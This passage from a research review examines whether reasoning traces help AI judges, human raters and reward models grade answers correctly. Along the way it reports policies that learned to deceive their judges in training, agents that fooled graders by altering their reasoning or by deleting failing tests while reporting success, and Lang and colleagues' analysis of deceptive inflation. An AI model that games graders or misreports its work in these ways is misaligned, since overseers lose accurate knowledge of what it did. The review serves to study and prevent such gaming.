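| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 62.8% → 61.8% | 64.0% → 67.4% | 80.4% → 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 77.2% → 77.2% | 73.0% → 70.4% | 90.0% → 55.8% |

All six judges passed more of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers when they saw its traces. GPT-4o passed 17% of the wrong answers without the traces and 87% with them, while Claude passed 12% without them and 63% with them. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when it leads to a wrong answer, but they did not test this. If they are right, better models could be harder to grade from their traces, at least on factual questions, where a judge can't check a claim by working through the steps.

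Some of the Claude figures are hard to explain. Even without seeing any traces, Claude rejected 9% of the right answers from Qwen3-8B and 71% of those from Qwen3-32B, although both sets of answers were only a few words long. The collapse with DeepSeek-V3.1's traces is better supported, because it appears with every judge.

Tu and colleagues also had the three Qwen3 models answer a question and then immediately say whether they were certain. The models passed about as many answers this way as when they judged the same outputs separately with the traces. Qwen3-8B, for example, passed 61.4% of its own answers immediately after producing them and 61.7% when judging them separately. Tu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning misleads a judge whether or not the judge has just produced it. This evidence is weak, though, because the traces had much less effect here than in the main experiment.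 They raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate by only eight points and barely changed its accuracy.

### What in the trace changes the verdict?

Tu and colleagues tested what the judges were responding to by inserting four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's traces, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The answers stayed the same. When the statements came at the start of the trace, Qwen3-8B's pass rate as a judge fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%. Llama 3.1 8B's pass rate barely changed, at 92.8%.

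In this set, 44.8% of the answers were right. DeepSeek-V3.1 therefore rejected nearly every right answer because of irrelevant remarks. Tu and colleagues interpret the result as an effect of fluency, since the insertions break up the argument. The judges may also have taken the stray facts as a sign that something had gone wrong with the model.

Replacing the true statements with false ones usually lowered pass rates further. With one false statement, such as an Earth year of 100 days, GPT-4o passed 13.4% of the answers, and with three, 7.8%. But it passed 23.4% with the version containing the most errors, so adding false statements did not consistently lower the pass rate.

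The position of the statements mattered more. When placed at the end of the trace, the four true statements lowered Qwen3-8B's pass rate only to 86.0% and GPT-4o's to 39.2%. Tu and colleagues compare this to a human reader who finds an error on the first line and distrusts everything after it.

A judge may also check only what the trace covers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) classifies the mistakes judges make when assessing another model's proposed solution. One of its tests is ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples. In 89–100% of false acceptances on ARC, the judge adopted the proposer's rule and went through the proposer's worked examples, but never tried the rule on the grid that would have shown it to be wrong. In false rejections, the judge usually argued its way to a slightly wrong rule of its own.

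Independent evidence can help a judge more reliably than the policy's reasoning trace. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) used a similar paired design but gave the judge the source material behind an answer, such as the article a model had summarised. On one benchmark, this raised the balanced accuracy of three judges from 57–59% to 78–80%. The cheapest judge did better with the source than the most expensive judge did without it, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much.

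In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the model replied that the passages it had found didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A trace would have revealed the mistake only if the model had copied that range into it.

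Extra text can also mislead a judge. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a plausible document that was not the real source, its false complaints per sound answer rose from 12.4 to 20.9.

### How newer judges handle traces

All ten of Tu and colleagues' judges date from 2024 or 2025. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer judges on a related task. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote solutions to 79 physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They wrote in numbered steps for a reader, so the solutions were tidier than a raw reasoning trace. Eight judges then looked for errors in the 237 solutions.

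Balanced accuracy ranged from 52.5% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, barely above chance, to 84.4% for Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged almost everything, including 92% of the sound solutions. Claude Fable 5 found 73% of the faulty solutions and wrongly flagged only 4% of the sound ones. The 2025 judges in Mittal and Arike's test wrongly flagged far more of the sound solutions, 40–55%, although the two tests used different problems.

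A solution can contain a real error and still reach the right answer. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained a false step. In eight of these, the error was in an exploratory passage or the model corrected it. In seven it was in a side remark, and in seven it was too small to affect the result. The argument for the answer failed in only two. A judge that identified errors perfectly and rejected every solution containing one would therefore have rejected 16% of the right answers, nearly always for a mistake that didn't affect the argument for the answer.

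Yeadon and colleagues also gave the judges the correct final answer. Average balanced accuracy rose from 64% to 80%, but the judges got no better at finding errors in solutions whose final answers were right. A program that ignored the reasoning and flagged every solution with a wrong final answer would have scored 89%.

They then gave seven of the judges a false reference for 82 faulty solutions, presenting each solution's own wrong answer as the verified one. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions when it had no reference answer and 19% when it had the false one. In 177 cases across the seven judges, a judge had identified the exact step where the solution first went wrong. With the false reference, the judge passed the solution in 98 of those cases.

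The judges also erred in the opposite direction. When sound solutions came with a wrong reference answer, the judges flagged 58 percentage points more of them as flawed. In 83% of the additional flags, the judge identified a correct step in the middle of the solution as the error. A judge's assessment of the answer evidently affects the errors it reports in the reasoning. A trace-reading grader that already treats an answer as right may therefore overlook errors it could have found, and one that treats the answer as wrong may report errors that don't exist.

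An August 2026 experiment by Algaba and colleagues, which Yeadon and colleagues cite, measured how much a trace helps a reader predict whether an answer is correct. The benefit varied substantially with the reader's strength and whether it could see the prompt. This agrees with Tu and colleagues' finding that traces affect weak and strong judges differently.

Several judges together may read traces better than one. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), from Amazon, reports that single judges, including frontier models, do poorly at finding defects in long traces. A group of open models that discussed their verdicts did significantly better, at 8–16% of the cost of a frontier judge. But adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, nine frontier judges carried only about as much information as two independent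 votes.

The review also finds that language models used as graders tend to be too lenient. In one test on MATH-500, such a grader passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Specialised reward models can be too strict instead. One passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Showing traces to a judge that is already too lenient could make it more so.

### Does a judge's own reasoning protect it?

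To save computing power, Tu and colleagues had their judges give verdicts without reasoning first. Judges that reason first might notice more false steps, and *OSReward* (2026) offers some support for this. It compares judges with thinking mode on and off as they evaluate AI agents that operate a computer. Thinking improved the accuracy of a small Qwen model by 2.8 percentage points and that of a much larger one by 0.9, so the benefit seems to shrink as the judge gets stronger.

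Thinking does not reliably stop an AI judge from being swayed by appearances. In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models as judges and added empty or faulty reasoning to the material being judged. Models trained to reason were generally no harder to mislead than ordinary ones. They resisted some faulty arguments better on factual questions but did worse on preference data, where there is no clear right answer. Telling the judges to reflect on their decision improved accuracy on factual tasks by up to 10%, but it helped little on preference data and sometimes made the reasoning models worse.

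*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports a similar result for judgements about the reliability of sources. The way a source presented its claims swayed three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B, whether their thinking was on or off. Turning thinking on made the effect larger or smaller, depending on the model.

*Thinking Reward Models Have a Self-Blind Spot* (ICML 2026) tests whether a judge can detect attempts to fool it. It compared three reward models trained on the same data. One returned only a score, another was a language model that wrote just the score, and the third wrote a critique first. The researchers made six kinds of superficial change to the responses. Five lowered the scores from all three models. The sixth raised the critique-writing model's score by 0.20 standard deviations and left the score-only model's unchanged.

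The researchers next asked the critique-writing model whether the response was an attempt to game it. This check made matters slightly worse, because it raised the scores of manipulated responses by 0.25 points and those of genuine ones by 0.21. Given one manipulated and one genuine response, a separate small model trained on about 1,400 examples would pick out the manipulated one about 97% of the time. Using the critique-writing model's own score would succeed 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. *Thinking Reward Models Have a Self-Blind Spot* therefore recommends that developers use a separate model to look for gaming. The effect on the scores was small and came from only one of the six changes, but a policy in training could still learn to exploit it.

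Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested judges under that kind of pressure in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b's scores as correct and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate them, some with reasoning and some without. The judges that reasoned generally agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely, although training narrowed the gap. The team then used the judges to train other models.

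Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges scored higher with those judges as training went on but lower with gpt-oss-120b, a clear sign that they were exploiting the judges' mistakes. The reasoning judges were harder to fool, and policies trained with them scored highly with gpt-oss-120b as well. But Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that these policies had learned to deceive the judges instead of doing the tasks well. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, and gave a small Llama model a win rate of about 90% against Gemini 2.0 Flash in a creative writing test.

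### Judging agents

When the policy is an agent, the judge may see its actions and what appeared on its screen, as well as its reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only the reasoning made judges mark more failed tasks as successful. Warning the judges helped only partly.

Judges already lean towards accepting agents' work. In the *OSReward* tests, 88% of the judges' errors were false acceptances. On tasks of more than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, because the judges saw only the last five screenshots, which were not enough to confirm that the agent had completed a long task. More screenshots would give the judge evidence the agent can't rewrite, whereas the agent's own account may be wrong about the steps the judge can't see.

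OpenAI's monitoring experiments showed that the trace is far more useful when the judge is looking for misbehaviour. If an agent writes that it is about to delete a failing test, a monitor can catch this without deciding whether the rest of the agent's reasoning is sound.

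## Do human raters label more accurately when they see the trace?

Seeing the trace may make raters slightly more accurate, but the most direct test so far is small. In that study, people who saw the trace accepted more right answers than people who didn't, and about as many wrong ones. In other experiments, readers often overlooked flaws in a model's reasoning, especially missing steps. Short pieces of evidence that raters can check themselves have a better record of helping.

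### With and without the trace

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 high school graduates to judge answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted people who knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict. The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25 and showed each group different material with the answers.

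| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them. But in their data, participants who saw raw traces accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. Their accuracy was almost seven points higher than without the trace, though still only ten points above random guessing. Each group made only about 200 judgments, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The weaker AI judges in the last section, by contrast, accepted many more wrong answers when they saw traces.

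The effect may depend on what the rater already knows. When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, their accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. When they said they knew the answer, their accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. The study deliberately recruited people who would seldom know the answers, so the second comparison is probably based on few judgments.

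Participants were poor judges of whether the trace had helped them. When they called it helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right 55.8% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and were right 66.7% of the time. Asking raters whether they find traces useful could therefore mislead a developer.

### Flaws that readers miss

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice bad reasoning when the verdict is debatable. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short scenario, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning traces intact and planted a single flaw in each of the others. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then how far they agreed with the verdict, then whether they would trust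 the system with similar judgments.

Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the cases with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. Some may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound cases. Missing steps were the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined ordinary reasoning from six models that handle images, so readers may most often meet the flaw they spot least well.

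Participants' trust in the system correlated strongly with their agreement with its verdict, with a correlation of 0.82. Those who missed a planted flaw rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7 on average, almost the same as the 3.23 from participants who read sound reasoning. Participants who reported an error gave an average rating of 1.99.

Participants may have stopped checking once they agreed with the verdict. They may also have rejected the verdict because they had spotted an error, since they answered the question about errors first. Park and colleagues say their results don't show that agreement reduces attention. Their evidence about tone is firmer because they assigned it at random. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5% when it used words such as "definitely" and "obvious". Tone had no clear effect on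 agreement or trust.

### The formats people prefer

A clearer layout might make reasoning easier to check. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six reasoning formats with 50 participants. GPT-5 solved the same problems in each format, and the researchers kept only the problems where all six versions reached the right answer. They then planted one error in some of the versions and asked participants to find it.

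The most popular format stated a plan before carrying it out. In this format, participants found the planted error in 57.1% of the flawed versions and reported errors in 19.2% of the sound ones. With a plain chain of steps, they found 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the sound versions. A third format, which broke the problem into smaller ones, got the most votes for making errors easy to locate. Participants found 90.5% of the errors in it but also had their highest false alarm rate, 20.8%.

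The preference was weak, with 13 of 50 votes for the plan format and 11 for the plain chain. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, since each participant checked each format only once. A rate of 7.7% would fit two false alarms in 26 cases, and 20.8% would fit five in 24. The gap in finding errors is large enough to take more seriously. However, these solutions averaged fewer than four steps, so the plain chain that did well here was far shorter than a raw trace of several thousand words.

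*Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) found a much stronger preference. Raters compared pairs of traces without knowing which prompting method had produced them. They judged traces with separate planning, monitoring and evaluation phases more trustworthy than ordinary chains of thought 82% of the time. Yet the same Qwen model answered almost equally well with both methods, scoring 91.7% and 90.9% on school math problems and 82.6% and 82.2% on a test of finding and correcting errors. Raters who see traces may therefore reward a style of reasoning that does little to improve the answers.

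### Predicting unsafe answers

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave people a task closer to monitoring. Seven computer science graduate students read harmful requests and the traces that open models had written in response, then predicted whether each final response would be safe (usually a refusal) or unsafe. One group first studied 100 labelled examples, while the other got only instructions. Both groups then made predictions for 60 new cases.

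| Group | F1 | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| With training examples | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Without training examples | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

F1 is high only if most of the responses a rater calls safe are safe and the rater finds most of the safe ones. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. Someone who always answered "unsafe" might have come close to the accuracy of 0.76, because up to 75% of the responses in the researchers' data were unsafe.

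The group with training examples did worse on all three measures. In interviews, annotators said they relied on cues such as the length of the trace or the word "illegal", but these had no consistent connection with the response. The model could still comply with a request described as harmful in the trace. One annotator spent more than an hour on the examples without finding a usable strategy. With only three or four people in each group, the differences in F1 and accuracy are too small to show that the examples did harm, but they clearly didn't help much.

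Nobody in this study made predictions from the request alone, so the study can't show how much the traces contributed. But better information was available, since a simple classifier trained on the model's activations from the same 100 examples had a higher F1 than either group.

### Evidence a rater can check

*Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues, 2022), an older paper, found a clear benefit from showing raters a rationale. Raters judged answers to 470 reading-comprehension questions, half of them answered correctly. They all saw the question, the passage and the answer, and some also saw highlighting on the part of the passage that the system had used.

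Highlighting raised the odds of a correct judgment by about 27%. A rater who was right 70% of the time without it would be right about 75% of the time with it. Highlighting also cut about 21 seconds from the 322 seconds that raters typically took over a set of questions. In another version, the system added short notes in brackets to explain words such as "she" or "this painting". Raters who saw these notes saved about 36 seconds, and their odds of a correct judgment rose by about 17%.

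These rationales differed from a modern reasoning trace in at least three ways. They were short, averaging 62 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 492 for the passages. The task was easier to check because the evidence was in the passage. The rationale was nearly always a direct extract, so a rater could see at once whether it supported the answer. A trace from a hard physics problem may run to thousands of words and not refer to anything outside itself.

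Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment can't show which of these differences matters most, but later work suggests it is the last. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. A separate AI assistant searched the web for evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. They tested ten versions of the assistant, which showed raters different parts of this material. Raters relied on the assistant too much when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. When they saw only the search results and quotations, they were more accurate where the assistant was right and no less accurate where it was wrong.

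The effect was large enough to improve the whole grading system. The AI alone labeled about 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when unaided people labeled the sentences the AI was least confident about, and to 91.3% when those people were also given the evidence. But as the raters gained experience, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that favored a conclusion began to lower their accuracy.

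The assistant in these experiments was not the model under assessment, so its reasoning was not strictly a trace, but other studies of explanations find a similar pattern. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared ChatGPT's explanations with retrieved passages, and Jain and colleagues credit it with showing that passages avoid over-reliance. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a source document. Adding either relevant passages or an AI explanation made them faster without making them less accurate. They accepted more answers when given the explanation and fewer when given the passages.

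Expertise offers limited protection against misleading reasoning. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and crowd workers on teaching decisions, showing an AI suggestion with each one. Written reasoning made both groups more likely to accept wrong suggestions. When a wrong suggestion came with reasoning but no highlighting, the tutors were wrong 75.0% of the time and the crowd workers 79.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

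### Time and fatigue

Raw traces are also tiring to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed 100 people either DeepSeek R1's traces or one of three tidier alternatives, including summaries. On a five-point scale, readers rated the raw traces 3.46 and the summaries 4.54 for how easily they could follow each step. They rated mental demand at 4.65 for the raw traces and 2.87 for the summaries. Readers did not have to catch errors in the traces, so the study measured effort and not accuracy.

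Two of Chan and colleagues' annotators estimated that studying the 100 training examples properly would take at least 12 hours and 20 hours respectively, or about 7 to 12 minutes per example. One annotator thought such careful work deserved at least $20 an hour. At $20 an hour, reading each trace would cost $2.40 to $4, compared with about a dollar or more for an ordinary human preference label.

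A visual layout may not help if the questions are already easy. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display traces, participants judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw text, and 16 and 17 with the two visual versions. Some participants became more doubtful after reading a model's repeated self-checks. Most of the others said understanding the reasoning made them more confident.

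Researchers often shorten the trace instead. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) used a model to rewrite full traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were considered too long for participants. Each rewrite gave three reasons for the decision and had to sound "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". The result is easy to read, but it is no longer a record of the original reasoning, so a rater would miss any abandoned attempt or skipped check it left out.

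### What raters see in practice

Annotators do see traces when the trace is what they are labelling. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) told annotators to read the question, trace and answer, then judge whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer. It explicitly told them not to judge whether the answer was correct. For *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), six volunteers decided whether a model had changed its approach partway through a trace. The researchers cut each trace to 4,096 characters and hid the model's identity and any sign of whether its answer was correct. Hiding correctness was sensible because knowing the result could affect how a rater reads the reasoning.

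Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a public chat service that occasionally asks users to compare two responses side by side. Users can vote for the left response, the right one, both or neither, and the service hides the names of both models until they vote.

Users can still tell how long a model takes to respond when its name is hidden. Showdown's users tended to prefer responses that loaded more slowly, and Scale AI suggests that they may have taken the wait as a sign of deeper thought. Even so, Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower with extended thinking on (1,067) than with it off (1,094). Extended thinking helped Claude models on difficult prompts, but most of the users' prompts were easier.

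Anonymity also gives these sites a reason not to show raw traces. On Arena, another site where people compare models, unreleased models can appear under codenames. A trace's style can reveal which model wrote it, so showing the trace could identify a codenamed model.

### Labelling the answer before reading the trace

A rater who starts with the trace may adopt its conclusion before considering any alternative. In the date example, a rater who first works out the answer alone will notice that 14 and 13 don't match. A two-step procedure would preserve that first judgment:

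1. The rater sees the prompt and the answer, gives a label and a level of confidence, and can't change them later.
2. The rater then sees the trace, gives a second label, and notes which passage caused any change.

With outputs whose correct labels are known, the effect of the trace is easy to calculate:

change in accuracy = (wrong labels corrected − right labels spoiled) / all labels

Suppose a rater gets 70 of 100 labels right before seeing the trace. If the rater then corrects 12 mistakes but changes 7 correct labels to wrong ones, accuracy rises to 75%. As with AI judges, counting these changes separately for right and wrong answers would show whether the trace had only made the rater more lenient.

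No published study appears to have tested this procedure with reasoning traces. The nearest support is work from 2021, cited by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants who said they knew an answer had to write it down before seeing the model's, but this covered only some of the judgments, and the study had no comparison group that skipped the step.

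A proper test would need a control group that takes a second look without seeing the trace, because people change their minds anyway, as the repeated comparisons in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study showed. It should also include a group that sees the trace from the start, to measure how much the order matters. Raters who have already chosen a label might defend it and ignore a real flaw in the trace, so the procedure could replace one bias with another.

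Reading every trace would still take a lot of time. Park and colleagues suggest examining the reasoning more closely when the user and the model disagree. Under the two-step procedure, a developer could reveal the trace only when the rater initially rejects the answer or is unsure. This would save time but miss wrong answers that the rater confidently accepted, so the developer would also need to reveal the traces for a random sample of accepted answers. Park and colleagues haven't tested their suggestion either.

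## What does a reward model learn from labels made with or without the trace?

A reward model learns to predict labels from whatever text its developers give it. If the labellers, whether people or AI judges, saw the trace and the reward model doesn't, it lacks information that explains some of the labels. A reward model that reads traces the labellers never saw can learn to reward habits of reasoning that nobody has judged. Giving both the same material avoids these problems, but the reward model still learns the labellers' mistakes.

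### The four combinations

| Labellers see | Reward model reads | What it can learn | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Answer | Which answers look good to someone who hasn't seen the work | Right answers reached by faulty methods score well |
| Trace and answer | Trace and answer | How labellers judge the reasoning and the answer together | It copies labellers' mistakes about traces |
| Trace and answer | Answer | An average of verdicts that depended on different traces | The trace's influence turns into noise or attaches to features of the answer |
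| Answer | Trace and answer | Which traces tend to come with good answers | It rewards features that merely accompany good answers |

A reward model that reads traces doesn't necessarily check them, even if its labellers did. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and Wang, 2025) found that deleting the question barely changed the scores that leading reward models gave to solutions, while changing numbers or breaking up the flow of the reasoning changed them a lot. The scores therefore can't depend much on whether a solution answers the question. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) similarly concludes that current models for scoring reasoning steps work mainly as "fluency detectors".

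When only the labellers see the trace, the reward model has to give identical answers the same score. In the earlier example, a coding agent reports 100 times that all tests pass, and labellers who carefully read the traces reject the 10 reports whose traces mention a deleted test. If all the reports have the same wording, the reward model can learn only that about 90% of them are acceptable.

If the wording varies, the reward model can learn to score reports by their wording. Suppose 6 of the 10 rejected reports are very short, as are 9 of the 90 accepted ones. Labellers have then rejected 40% of the short reports and about 5% of the longer ones, so the reward model learns to give short reports lower scores. It penalises the nine short reports that labellers accepted, and a policy trained on its scores can avoid the penalty by writing longer reports while deleting just as many tests.

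In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input. A trace that only the labellers saw fits this definition. They prove that standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

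The Borda count depends on how often an answer wins, not by how much. Suppose the agent can report either "all tests pass" or "three of four tests pass". Labellers who see the trace prefer the first report in the 80% of cases where the agent fixed the code, and the second in the 20% where it deleted a test. A reward model that doesn't see the traces learns that "all tests pass" wins 80% of the time and scores it higher. But if a real fix is worth 10 points, an honest partial fix 7 and a deleted test −50, then "all tests pass" is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 points on average, compared with 7 for the honest partial fix.

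Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the reward model to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that something outside the input affects the labels. They tested this on a dataset that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, and the method detected the conflict between them. It might also flag answers whose quality depends on an unseen trace, but they didn't test that.

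In the opposite mismatch, the reward model sees the traces but the labellers saw only the answers. Suppose the phrase "let me double-check" appears in 70% of the traces for preferred answers and 40% of the traces for rejected ones. When only one trace in a pair contains the phrase, choosing that output matches the label about 78% of the time, if the two traces are independent. The phrase is useful evidence as long as the policy's habits stay the same. Once the phrase earns reward, the policy can write it in every trace, whether or not it checks anything.

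### What random errors do

Suppose labellers would prefer one answer to another with probability p, but a share e of the labels flip at random. The share of labels that favour the first answer becomes:

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.1, this gives 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of the preference, ln(p / (1 − p)), so here the difference falls from 1.39 to 1.05.

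Rearranging the formula shows why random errors do limited damage:

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If fewer than half of the labels flip, the answer that labellers prefer still wins most comparisons. In the example, its lead over an even split shrinks from 30 to 24 percentage points, so a developer needs at least one and a half times as many labels to establish the lead with the same confidence.

The strongest preferences shrink the most. When a 99% preference becomes 89.2%, its log-odds fall by more than half, from 4.60 to 2.11, while a 55% preference that becomes 54% loses only a fifth of its log-odds. The reward model therefore understates the gap between two answers when one is clearly better.

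If a developer knows the flip rate, the training penalty can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. The same algebra applies to a reward model's penalty:

corrected penalty = [(1 − e) × penalty for the recorded label − e × penalty for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

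In the earlier date example, the penalty was 0.20 for the correct label, "14 days", and 1.70 for the mistaken label, "13 days". With e = 0.1, the corrected penalties are about 0.01 and 1.89. If nine labels in ten are correct, the corrected penalties average 0.20, the same as with perfect labels. At e = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because the labels are then random and carry no information about the correct answer.

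*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%. Repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed 68% of the time, which suggests a rate at the top of that range. If each verdict flips independently with probability e, two verdicts agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which equals 68% when e = 0.2. A single rate is a simplification, because labellers disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out.

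Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the effect by flipping labels in a public preference dataset and training two small reward models on the result. With 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for one model and 32.6% for the other. This is similar to the formula's prediction that the log-odds of an 80% preference halve at a flip rate of 22%.

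*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found a gradual decline. Its reward model scored 84.3% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Replacing a quarter of the training labels with random ones lowered the score to 80.4%, and replacing half lowered it to 75.7%. Random labels do less harm than flipped ones because some of them are right by chance. Scores fell more on reasoning tasks and difficult chat questions than on safety.

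Which labels are wrong affects a reward model as much as how many are wrong. When Wu flipped 30% of the labels, the reward signal stayed largely intact if the flipped pairs had the clearest differences, but it was nearly destroyed if they were the closest pairs. If traces mostly change the grader's choice when two answers look about equally good, hiding the traces from the reward model could do more damage than randomly flipping the same number of labels. This is an inference, since Wu didn't test labels influenced by traces.

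Noisy labels also made the reward models rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped. Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The model trained with half its labels flipped chose no better than chance, but the scores it gave its picks still rose with the number of responses, so a developer who saw only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

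### Errors that more data won't remove

Systematic errors push labels in the same direction. Suppose labellers who ignored fluency would prefer a correct answer with a clumsy trace to a wrong answer with a fluent trace 60% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.41 in favour of the correct answer. If fluency shifts the log-odds by 0.81 towards the wrong answer, labellers will prefer the correct answer only 40% of the time.

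The measured share might easily fall between 30% and 50% with 100 labels, but it will almost certainly fall between 39% and 41% with 10,000. The extra labels make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. The correction for random flips doesn't help either, because it assumes that labels are equally likely to flip in both directions.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes a similar argument about labellers under stress. If stress persistently pushes judgements one way, the bias remains even when the labellers work independently. Shared conditions can also make labellers' errors similar, so each additional label adds less new information. The paper proposes ways to look for this bias but doesn't measure it. The statistical argument also applies to a shared liking for fluent traces.

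Such a liking is plausible, because Tu and colleagues' weaker judges passed many more wrong answers when they were shown the traces. A reward model that takes the trace as input can learn to reward fluency directly. One that takes only the answer might learn to reward the answering style of whichever policy produces the most persuasive traces. Checking a sample of labels against known right answers can reveal the bias if the sample includes wrong answers with fluent traces.

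### Labellers with a partial view

Even a perfectly consistent labeller can reward the wrong behaviour if they cannot see all of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what policies learn from people who see only part of what happened.

In their model, a task produces a sequence of states s, such as commands, files and error messages, with a true value G(s). The rater sees only the observations o, such as a log. From these the rater forms a belief B(s | o), the probability that s happened given what they saw, and values the work at its average under that belief:

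V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over all s

The rater then prefers o to o′ with probability σ(β(V(o) − V(o′))), where a higher β means more consistent choices. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to V, how good the work looks. Standard training treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so with enough comparisons it teaches the policy to maximise V instead of G.

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong:

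- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy makes the rater overestimate its work by more, on average, and appears to perform better as a result.
- **Overjustification:** the policy makes the rater underestimate its work by less, on average, but actually performs worse because of the effort this takes.

They prove that when training favours a policy that isn't truly the best, at least one of these must occur relative to a truly best policy that training doesn't favour. The proof assumes that the same states always produce the same observations.

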